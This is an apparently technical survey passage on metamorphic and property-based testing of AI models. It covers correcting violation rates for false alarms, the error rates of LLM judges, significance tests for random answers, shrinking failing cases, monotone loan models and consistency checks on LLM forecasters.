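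On average, the models violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, followed by Llama 3.1 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Violation rates varied far more between relations than between models. Changing capital letters produced violations in 10% of tests, paraphrasing in 17%, and replacing words with their antonyms, which should change the answer, in 27%. The highest rate, 80%, came from swapping two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, which should make the model give the opposite relationship. An average over 36 relations therefore depends heavily on which relations the tester includes.

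The datasets came with correct answers, so the researchers could compare metamorphic testing with checking answers against those labels. In about 37 of every 100 tests, the model's answer to the source input was wrong, but the metamorphic relation failed in only about 10 of those 37. A model that misreads a text often misreads the paraphrase in the same way. The relation also failed in another 11 of every 100 tests where the source answer was correct, so checking only the source answers would have missed these cases. Such failures usually point to a problem with the follow-up answer.

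The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and the other two models from 2024, so the 18% is not an estimate for the leading models of late 2026. The resume edits that Roy and colleagues tried on two newer models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are also metamorphic tests, with a directional relation.

### False alarms

A reported violation can come from a faulty test. Cho and colleagues checked 967 of the reported violations by hand (their introduction gives the number as 937) and judged 62% to be real. False alarms made up none of the reports for some combinations of relation and task and 70% for others.

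Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause. In one test, a relation that introduces spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. A model that no longer recognises the question has not broken any sensible rule. A change can also be valid for one task but not another. Zheng and colleagues illustrate an equality relation by replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent", which should leave a label of "positive" unchanged. But if the model gives a numerical score, as in Cho and colleagues' sentiment task, the score should arguably rise, and a test for equal scores would raise a false alarm.

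The comparison of answers can also fail. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to rate the similarity of free-form answers, and counted two answers as equivalent above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. Two answers that score 0.6 count as neither, so they would violate both an equality relation and a difference relation. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the comparison did not count "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning as equivalent. In the task about relations, a model could correctly call Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and the "successor" in another.

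Repeating a test does not reliably remove false alarms. The researchers reran about 99,000 reported violations nine more times, and 28% recurred in all ten runs. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real ones recurred every time, compared with 46% of those caused by a faulty change to the input. Every rerun uses the same bad paraphrase, so a violation that always recurs may be a mistake in the test.

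Filtering the inputs works better. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small models trained for a single classification task. Deleting an influential word from each film review changed the label from DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model, in 17.57% of cases. They then kept an edit only if a second model classified the original and edited texts as implying each other and a third scored the edited text as about as fluent as the original. This reduced the rate to 1.71%.

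Human annotators agreed that 94.7% of the edits that passed the check on meaning kept the original label, but they also judged many of the rejected edits valid, so the filter discards some genuine violations. The threshold for mutual implication was also low, at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. One example in the paper changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This edit passes both thresholds, though most readers would probably call the second sentence negative.

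*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) discounts doubtful tests instead of removing them. It multiplies the failure rate by the similarity between the original and edited texts. A relation with a failure rate of 68% but a similarity of only 0.11 scores 0.07, while one with a failure rate of 33% and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. The score helps to rank relations, but it does not estimate the violation rate, because a similarity of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of the reported violations are real.

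### Correcting the violation rate

The simplest way to correct for false alarms is to multiply the reported rate by the share of reports that are real. For Cho and colleagues, the reported rate is 18% and 60% of reports are real, which gives a corrected rate of about 11%, though this figure depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that 60% of all reported violations are real. The researchers checked three violations for every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. Suppose one relation produces 300 reports in 1,000 tests, 40% of them real, and another produces 50 in 1,000, 90% of them real. Sampling both equally gives an estimate that 65% of reports are real. Multiplying this by the reported rate of 350 in 2,000, or 17.5%, gives a corrected rate of 11.4%. The true rate is lower, at 8.3%, because only 120 reports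 from the first relation and 45 from the second are real.

The calculation also assumes that the human checkers were right and that the oracle missed no real violations. The second assumption is doubtful because Cho and colleagues chose similarity thresholds that caught 75% of the real violations in preliminary data and missed the rest.

A general formula accounts for both kinds of error. Let θ be the true violation rate and p the rate that the oracle reports. The oracle's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it reports a violation when there is one. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it reports none when there is none. Reports consist of detected violations and false alarms, so

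p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose 18% of tests report a violation, 60% of those reports are real, and the sensitivity is 75% for every task. Real reports then make up 10.8% of tests, and since they are three-quarters of the violations, the true rate is 14.4%. The other 7.2% of tests are false alarms. They come from the 85.6% of tests without a violation, so the specificity is about 91.6%. Entering these values in the formula also gives 14.4%. The shortcut of multiplying 18% by 60% assumes a sensitivity of 100%.

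Specificity matters most when violations are rare. With a specificity of 91.6%, the oracle would report violations in 8.4% of tests even for a model that never broke the rule. If the reported rate is below 8.4%, the formula gives a negative number, which testers replace with zero.

The tester has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a sample of tests that people have judged as well as the oracle. Checking only the reported violations, as Cho and colleagues did, cannot reveal the sensitivity, because any missed violations are among the tests that passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

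Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of tests, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration cases without and with a real violation. In the example above, with 10,000 tests and 100 calibration cases of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about 14.4% ± 7.3 percentage points. Running more tests hardly helps, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Raising m₀ to 1,000 narrows the margin to about 3.1 points, while raising m₁ to 1,000 instead leaves it at about 7.1. When most tests contain no violation, the tester learns more by having people check additional cases of that kind.

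### When the judge is a language model

Many testers ask an LLM to decide whether two answers agree or whether a paraphrase kept its meaning. The formula still applies, but the judge's error rates may depend on which model's answers it is judging. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid for a new set of tests if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is truly correct. A tester could then calibrate the judge once and use the same q₁ and q₀ for every model.

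Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can be badly misleading. Two LLM judges marked answers to exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarised each judge's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had an estimated J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. The other judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar gap, so Gemma 4's relation to Gemma 3 cannot fully explain the difference. In one biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave a confident result that favoured the less accurate model.

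J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so a weak judge magnifies every other error. At a J of 0.18, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 5.5 points. In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ was more stable. It starts from the rate that people found in a sample of the tested model's own answers, then adjusts it by comparing the judge's verdicts on that sample with its verdicts on the full set. PPI++ requires new human labels for every model. Fiedler studied right and wrong answers to exam questions, but a judge of axiom violations could have the same problem if, for example, it finds contradictions more easily in one model's brief answers than in another's long ones.

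Metamorphic tests are harder to validate when an LLM also writes the follow-up inputs. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to paraphrase texts and also tested Hermes 2, which they acknowledge may have introduced bias. The calibration set should therefore consist of complete tests, so that people check the paraphrase as well as the comparison of answers.

### Comparing distributions of answers

Even with perfect paraphrases and a perfect judge, comparing single answers can give false alarms because the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a model labels a hypothesis "neutral" in 85% of runs and "entailment" in 15%, with either of two wordings. The wording has no effect, but a test that runs each version once will get different labels 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15).

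Statistical metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing many answers to the source input with many answers to the follow-up input. In *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, Yoo credits the idea to Guderlei and Mayer. Yoo applies it to a program that uses random search to choose software features within a budget. Reordering the list of features should not affect the quality of the result, so Yoo runs the program repeatedly on both lists and compares the scores with a significance test. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies the method to neural networks whose training starts from random weights.

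When the answers are labels, a tester can compare them with a permutation test. Suppose a model answers "neutral" in 17 of 20 runs on the source input and in 9 of 20 on the paraphrase. If the wording had no effect, any division of the 40 answers into two groups of 20 would be equally likely. Only about 2% of those divisions would produce a gap at least this large, so chance is a poor explanation. For directional relations, the tester counts only gaps in the forbidden direction, such as a lower average score for the better resume.

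Comparing free-form answers requires a measure of similarity. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure how similar the source answers are to one another and how similar the source answers are to the follow-up answers. The difference between these two sets of similarities is the size of the effect. They then shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces an effect at least as large.

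They tried this on a medical question by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to change them. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, and two of the four other roles did. For Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, three medical roles had significant effects and no other role did. The size of an effect is hard to interpret without the shuffling. For GPT-4, "doctor" scored 0.22, which is within the range that chance produces.

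A non-significant result does not show that the relation holds. Rauba and colleagues note that their test can detect only changes that the similarity measure picks up. For example, two medical answers that differ only in one dose might score as almost identical.

Running many tests brings back the problem of accumulating false alarms. Rauba and colleagues tested nine models with eight roles and found that 18 of the 72 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, they suggest dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which requires more answers per prompt to keep the same power. A tester who wants to estimate the violation rate can instead keep the 5% level and apply the correction formula, because a significance test is also an imperfect oracle, with a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity equal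 to its power. If 12.5% of input pairs give a significant result and the power is 80%, the estimated violation rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. But power depends on the size of the shift, so a tester who assumes 80% when many of the real shifts are small will underestimate the rate.

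## Generating test cases with property-based testing

Cho and colleagues took the source inputs for their metamorphic tests from existing datasets. In property-based testing, the tester instead states a general rule, and a program generates many random inputs to test it. If an input breaks the rule, the software looks for a simpler one that also breaks it. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool of about 300 lines for testing Haskell programs this way. *Hypothesis* (MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds, 2019) describes a successor for Python.

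### The loan rule as a program

The loan rule from Christakis and colleagues requires that an applicant refused at one income is still refused at a lower one. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, a short program can test the rule:

```
generate():
    income = random whole number from 10,000 to 150,000
    cut    = random whole number from 1 to 100,000
    debt   = random whole number from 0 to 2,000
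    score  = random whole number from 300 to 850
    return income, cut, debt, score

precondition(case):
    return income - cut >= 10,000

violates(case):
    first  = model's decision at income
    second = model's decision at income - cut
    return first is "refuse" and second is "approve"

shrink(case):
    for each simpler version (one number made smaller):
        if precondition(simpler) and violates(simpler):
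            return shrink(simpler)
    return case
```

The main loop draws a case, discards it if it fails the precondition, and otherwise runs the comparison. By default, QuickCheck stops at the first violation, after 100 valid cases have passed, or after drawing 1,000 candidates. A tester who wants a violation rate has to let the loop continue past the first violation and count every violation.

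Suppose the model approves everyone earning less than $20,000 because it learned from records in which a subsidised scheme did so. The generator might find an applicant with monthly debt payments of $731 and a credit score of 512, whom the model refuses at an income of $47,312 and approves at $18,940. The tester can't easily tell from this case which number matters. Shrinking lowers each number as far as it can while the violation persists. It ends with an applicant who has no debt and the lowest possible score, whom the model refuses at $20,000 and approves at $19,999, so the tester knows to examine how the model treats incomes around $20,000.

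Claessen and Hughes credit shrinking to a user, Andy Gill, who added a function that lists smaller versions of a failing input. Some of these may be invalid. If the function lowers an income without adjusting the cut, the second income may be negative, so the program above has to check the precondition again. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains how Hypothesis avoids this problem. It records the random bits that the generator used, shortens the record or lowers its value, and runs the generator again, so every shrunk case is one the generator could have produced. In the paper's example, a 25-bit record that produced a complicated tree diagram shrinks to 7 bits.

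Neither method is sure to find the simplest violation. *Shrinking a list* (Smallbone, 2012) describes a rule that fails on lists of one or three zeros but holds for two. Starting from three zeros, QuickCheck tries removing one. The rule holds for the resulting list, so QuickCheck stops without trying a single zero. Shrunk cases also don't belong in an estimate of the violation rate, because shrinking keeps only cases that break the rule.

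### Tests that are almost empty

A precondition can discard nearly every generated case. Suppose a tester generates two applicants independently and keeps only pairs in which the second has a lower income and the same debt and credit score. With the ranges above, about one pair in 2.2 million qualifies. The program above avoids this by generating the second applicant from the first.

Claessen and Hughes ran into the same problem when they tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list. They generated random lists and kept the sorted ones. In one run, QuickCheck found only 64 valid cases before it reached its limit. In another it found 100, but 81 were lists with at most one item. Lists that short are always sorted, whereas a random list of five different numbers has only a 1 in 120 chance of being sorted. A faulty function that works only on very short lists could easily pass such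 a test.

A condition on the program's output is harder to handle, because the generator cannot guarantee it. Claessen and Hughes also tested a program that looks for a way to make two logical expressions identical, and many of their rules applied only when it succeeded. All the rules passed, but in over 95% of the cases where the program succeeded, one of the expressions was a single variable, which matches almost anything. They then wrote a generator that started from one expression and replaced parts of it with variables in two different ways. This reduced the share of these trivial cases to 20–25%.

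The loan rule has such a condition: it applies only to applicants whom the model refuses at the higher income. If the model refuses 3% of the generated applicants, a run of 1,000 cases contains about 30 that could reveal a violation. The rest pass whatever the model does at the lower income. The tester should report both the total number of cases and the number that could reveal a violation. Generating weaker applicants produces more useful cases, but it changes the input distribution, so any violation rate then refers to weaker applicants.

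### Rules over several runs

NOMOS is a language by Christakis and colleagues for writing k-run rules. The tester writes input conditions after "requires", Python code that calls the model, and output conditions after "ensures", and software turns these into a testing program. The researchers wrote 30 rules for models trained on six datasets and ran 5,000 tests per rule with each of ten random seeds. The models violated 24 of the rules. On German credit records, a neural network violated 6 of 10 rules, with an average of about 295 distinct violations in 50,000 tests.

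No model violated the other six rules, but four of those six concerned features that almost never affected the decision, such as the instalment rate in the credit records. A loan model that ignores income would obey the loan rule for the same reason.

One rule requires a model to land a simulated spacecraft at least as often from an easier starting position as from a harder one. Testing it takes 20 runs, ten from each position. The runs are paired across the two positions, and both runs in a pair use the same random seed so that chance affects them equally.

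Running a model this often can be expensive, especially when a developer charges for each call. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) extends NOMOS with LAZ, which skips calls that cannot change the result. Suppose that after 15 landings the model has succeeded six times from the harder position and twice from the easier one. Only three landings from the easier position remain, so the model can succeed there at most five times. LAZ therefore reports a violation and skips the last five landings. For the loan rule, LAZ skips the second call if the model approves the loan at the higher income.

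Isychev and colleagues compared the two tools on 32 rules, with 1,000 tests per rule and five random seeds. LAZ found as many violations as NOMOS and was faster on 31 of the rules, with a median gain of 33%. It skipped 34% of calls on the credit records and 47% on images of handwritten digits, but only 4% in a simulation of a walking robot, where each test takes 20 runs.

### A pass rule for random answers

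If the bank uses an LLM, comparing single answers raises false alarms, as it did with paraphrases. An LLM that refuses a certain applicant in 80% of runs at either income will appear to break the rule in 16% of tests (0.8 × 0.2). Making ten calls at each income and comparing the totals, as in the spacecraft rule, does not solve the problem, because the LLM will refuse less often at the lower income in about 39% of tests by chance. Christakis and colleagues could control the simulator's random seed, but a tester who uses an LLM through its developer's servers usually cannot match the random draws this way.

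Restated for probabilities, as with transitivity, the axiom requires that the probability of refusal must not fall when income falls. One possible test makes 20 calls at each income and reports a violation if the LLM refuses at least seven fewer times at the lower income. If income has no effect, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2%. If the probability of refusal falls from 90% at the higher income to 50% at the lower, the test detects this about 72% of the time. Each case now takes 40 calls instead of two, but the idea behind LAZ can reduce this number. If the LLM refuses six times or fewer in the 20 calls at the higher income, a gap of seven is impossible, so the tester can skip the calls at the lower income.

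Developers have started using similar rules for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running an agent 10 to 50 times per task and requiring a minimum success rate. One of its sample rules is that an agent must never delete a file before backing it up. The guide requires success on every run for safety-critical tasks, but an agent that fails 1% of runs would still have about a 60% chance of passing all 50.

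*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. In Bhardwaj's experiments, a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78%.

Reading token scores, where the developer provides them, again avoids the repeated calls. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) did this for mortgage decisions, restricting an LLM's answer to A for approval or B for denial. It also checked whether average approval rates rose with credit scores. That is a weaker requirement than the axiom, because the average can rise even if some applicants would lose approval with a better score.

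### Shrinking when failures come and go

Random answers can make a shrinker accept simpler candidates that don't break the rule and discard ones that do. In the example where income has no effect, each candidate has a 16% chance of appearing to break the rule when the tester makes one call at each income. After 50 candidates, the shrinker is almost certain to have accepted at least one by mistake. If the probability of refusal instead falls from 90% to 50%, a single pair of calls shows the violation only 45% of the time, so the shrinker would often discard a valid candidate.

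The tester therefore has to apply the full pass rule to every candidate. With 40 calls each, 50 candidates take 2,000 calls. Even so, if the model obeys the axiom on all 50 and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that the shrinker will accept at least one as a violation. Testing the final case again with fresh calls guards against this.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, shrank failure-causing inputs for an elevator system, a mobile robot, and a robot arm whose actions come from a generative model. Running every candidate many times was too slow, so their faster methods accept reductions provisionally, repeat runs only when necessary, and undo any reduction that the repeated runs don't support. The shrunk inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because shrinking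 had removed events that added randomness.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied shrinking to the worked examples in a prompt. They deleted parts of the text as long as the model still translated two test requests into the same logical formulas. Across six models at two temperatures, they could remove an average of 65.3% of the characters. They ran each shortened prompt that passed a second time and rejected it if the answer changed. Two runs are a weak check because a model that gives the right answer 80% of the time passes both 64% of the time.

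### Changing an income in a text

In a table of applicants, a program can change the income and nothing else. The closest equivalent for an LLM is a fixed template. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) uses a template for a $10,000 loan application. The applicant always earns $50,000, pays $500 a month towards debts and has a credit score of 680, and only personal details such as age and education vary. A tester of the loan rule could instead fix the personal details and vary the income.

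Even this edit can change more than the income. If the template also stated that debt payments take up 12% of income, a lower income would make the application inconsistent. If the income fell to $3,000 a year, a model might interpret the figure as a full-time worker's monthly salary and treat the applicant as richer. A shrinker tends to produce such cases because it keeps lowering the numbers. The generator needs a realistic minimum income, and it should recalculate any figure that depends on income.

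The risk of changing something besides the income is greater when another LLM rewrites the whole application. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an LLM that approved a loan for a dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584, but rejected a version with the same financial details and frequent grammatical errors. If the rewriting LLM lowered the income and also corrected the grammar, the loan model might approve an application it had rejected because the grammar was better. The tester can check for this by having the rewriting LLM rewrite the application without changing the income. If that also turns a rejection into an approval, the rewriting is a likely cause.

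### Random, model-written and guided cases

A random generator is the simplest choice. If it draws each case independently from a fixed distribution, the share of cases that violate the axiom estimates the violation rate. But the generator may find few violations when they are rare.

LLMs can now write both the generators and the rules. Naziri, Qin and colleagues tried two LLM-based test writers on ten programs, including databases, compilers and the software that runs LLMs, in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026). They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated existing reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the rest and had fixed 23. All ten programs were conventional software, including those that run LLMs. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), researchers have only begun to adapt property-based testing to agents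 themselves.

An LLM can also write the test cases directly, such as loan applications in varied wording. The violation rate then applies to the applications the LLM tends to write, which may differ from those a bank receives. If the LLM writes 100 applications in one conversation, they may also resemble each other and so provide less evidence than 100 independent cases.

Guided search uses earlier results to choose the next case. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which should give the same evaluation to equivalent versions of a position. They first generated positions at random, then looked for larger inconsistencies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and combines the most promising cases. For the strongest version they tested, the genetic algorithm found up to nine times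 as many failures as random generation.

Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, guide the search with a simpler model that imitates the one under test:

1. Give the real model random inputs and train a decision tree or small neural network on its answers.
2. Translate this stand-in and the opposite of the rule into logical formulas.
3. Have a solver look for values that satisfy both. Any solution is an input on which the stand-in breaks the rule.
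4. Try that input on the real model. If the real model breaks the rule too, save the case. If the two models disagree, add the real model's answer to the training data.
5. Retrain the stand-in and repeat.

Sharma and colleagues evaluated MLCheck on 56 models, repeating each experiment 20 times. One rule they tested was that changing only a person's gender must not change the model's decision. The better version of MLCheck found the most violations in eight of the ten classifiers that two specialised tools could also handle. For rules such as "every actor is a person", MLCheck found violations in 17 of 36 combinations of model and rule, compared with 12 for Hypothesis.

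The largest difference was on a rule about images in which certain pixels had preset values. Hypothesis typically searched for about 40 minutes and then reported that it could not satisfy the precondition. The neural-network version of MLCheck found a violation in every run. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the 100 pixels per image were too many for Hypothesis. The precondition may also have contributed, because if each pixel had 256 possible values, a random image would match two preset pixels only once in 65,536 attempts. The comparison would have been fairer if Hypothesis had used a generator that set those pixels directly.

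MLCheck does not handle rules about probabilities, and its stand-ins take a fixed list of features, so it cannot directly test an LLM that reads free text. If the solver finds no violation, this proves only that the stand-in obeys the rule.

Guided search finds more violations than random testing because it makes more of its calls where violations are common, so its results can't be used to estimate the violation rate. Suppose 1% of a bank's applicants would reveal a violation. A random test of 1,000 applicants would find about ten. A guided search might find 90 in the same number of calls, but the rate among applicants is still 1%. Many of the 90 may also be small variations on one case. A tester can use a random sample to estimate the rate and a separate search to find violations for developers to fix.

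### Networks that are monotone by construction

For the loan rule, a developer can sometimes avoid the need to search for violations by building the model so that none can occur. Consider a network with one hidden layer that gives each applicant the score

s = Σⱼ vⱼ g(wⱼ × income + cⱼ),

where cⱼ depends on the applicant's other details and g is a function that never decreases. If all the weights wⱼ and vⱼ are zero or positive, a higher income can never lower the score. The bank refuses applicants whose score is below a fixed limit, so anyone refused at one income is also refused at every lower income, including incomes that no tester has tried. Wang and Gupta's constrained models, described earlier, rely on the same kind of guarantee.

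The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then have a solver prove that it obeys the rule. MLCheck's solver could do this if it worked on the real model instead of a stand-in, but the calculations quickly become difficult. Sharma and colleagues limited the weights of their stand-in networks to three decimal places to keep the solver fast. By default, those networks had only two hidden layers of ten neurons.

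*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* argues that in credit scoring, a built-in guarantee of monotonicity also helps auditors, because it still holds after retraining and when the model's calculations involve randomness. The paper's experiments used only synthetic data. Testing remains useful even for models meant to be monotone. Sharma and colleagues note that earlier work found violations in classifiers whose training methods were supposed to prevent them.

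This construction does not work for a model that takes free text as input. The formula relies on income being a single number with its own weights. An LLM receives income as tokens, and the same digits may appear elsewhere in the application as an age, a debt or a house number. Tokens have no order from worse to better, so requiring positive weights would not make the model favour higher incomes.

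A bank could use an LLM only to read the income and other details from an application, and leave the decision to a monotone network. The guarantee would then cover the network but not the LLM's reading of the application. If the LLM misread $19,000 as $190,000, an applicant refused at $25,000 could still be approved at $19,000. The tester would still have to check the LLM, but could do so by comparing the numbers it extracts with those in the application.

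## Measuring how serious a violation is

Counting violations ignores their size. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.51, and another gives both 0.75. Both break the rule that the two probabilities must sum to 1, the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.50, but each counts as one violation. A count can even favor the forecaster with the larger total error. If the first is off by 0.01 on all of 100 pairs of questions, and the second is off by 0.50 on ten pairs and obeys the rule on the other 90, the first has ten times as many violations but only a fifth of the total error.

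Ignoring small gaps helps only a little, because with a tolerance of 0.05, a gap of 0.06 still counts the same as a gap of 0.50. The tester needs to measure the size of a violation, preferably in a way that also works for rules with more than two probabilities.

### The profit a bettor can guarantee

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against its probabilities. If the bettor could trade without limit at fixed prices, even a tiny inconsistency would allow an unlimited profit, so the paper assumes a market in which prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives log(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss.

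For an event A with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V(p, q) = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p + q = 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6,

V = −2 log(√0.20 + √0.30) ≈ 0.010.

The bettor earns this by moving the price of A from 0.50 to about 0.449 and the price of not-A from 0.60 to about 0.551, so that the two prices sum to 1. If A happens, the bettor loses 10.65 cents on the first trade and gains 11.66 cents on the second. If A does not happen, the bettor gains 9.62 cents on the first and loses 8.61 cents on the second. The profit is about one cent either way. Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as their threshold, so a forecaster fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least that large.

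*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead keeps prices fixed and limits the bettor's total stake to one unit. For the negation rule, the guaranteed profit is then half the gap.

| P(A), P(not-A) | Gap | Profit, moving prices | Profit, fixed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.05 |
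| 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.288 | 0.25 |

From the first row to the last, the gap and the fixed-price profit both grow 50-fold, while the moving-price profit grows nearly 2,900-fold. The middle rows have the same gap, but the moving-price profit is almost six times as high in the third row. A probability of 0.89 for A implies 0.11 for not-A, which is 11 times the stated 0.01. That ratio would matter to an insurer who sets premiums by the probability of a rare loss, while someone making a single small bet at the stated prices would care only about the gap.

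Paleka and colleagues also used a measure that allows for noise. It compares the gap with the error expected from a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. With 100 simulations per question, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would be about 1.4 standard deviations from consistency.

### Ten checks on forecasts

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr showed in 2023 that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave inconsistent forecasts even on simple rules such as negation. They scored each rule differently, so the scores were hard to compare or combine. Paleka and colleagues used the same two measures for each of ten rules. The last column of the table shows how a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question would score.

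| Check | Rule | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | Pass |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | Pass |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Pass |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Pass |
| And | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Pass |
| Or | The larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | Pass |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fail |
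| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fail |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | Fail |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × (1 − P(B)) | Pass |

The researchers automated the test in four steps:

1. **Collect questions.** They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that an LLM had written from news articles. All had known answers from mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended.
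2. **Write related questions.** GPT-4o turned a question into its negation, for example, or two questions into "A and B" and "A or B". An LLM also rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A further check removed sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relation.
3. **Ask for forecasts.** The forecaster answered each question separately.
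4. **Score each set.** Software calculated the guaranteed profit and the noise-based measure.

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tested eight LLMs, some both with and without a prompt to reason step by step, usually on 500 sets of questions per check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles. Its results also show that similar failure rates can hide differences in severity. On the news questions, it failed the negation and CondCond checks about equally often, at 52% and 54%, but the average profit was 0.08 for negation and only 0.04 for CondCond.

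### Consistency and accuracy

A tester can measure consistency immediately, but can measure accuracy only once the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested whether consistency predicts accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

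Less consistent forecasters usually had worse Brier scores. The profit measure, averaged over all ten checks, had a correlation of 0.62 with Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. The Cond check had the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

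These figures come from a small group of forecasters, and the researchers left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. They also note that better models may be better at both tasks. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so general ability could explain part of the link.

Passing consistency checks does not show that a forecaster is accurate. The forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks, yet its Brier score is exactly 0.25 whatever happens. It fails the Cond check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, which gives a profit of 0.069, nearly seven times the threshold. Even a perfectly consistent forecaster can be useless. Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster certain of a single outcome such as every stock rising by exactly 150%, would pass all ten checks.

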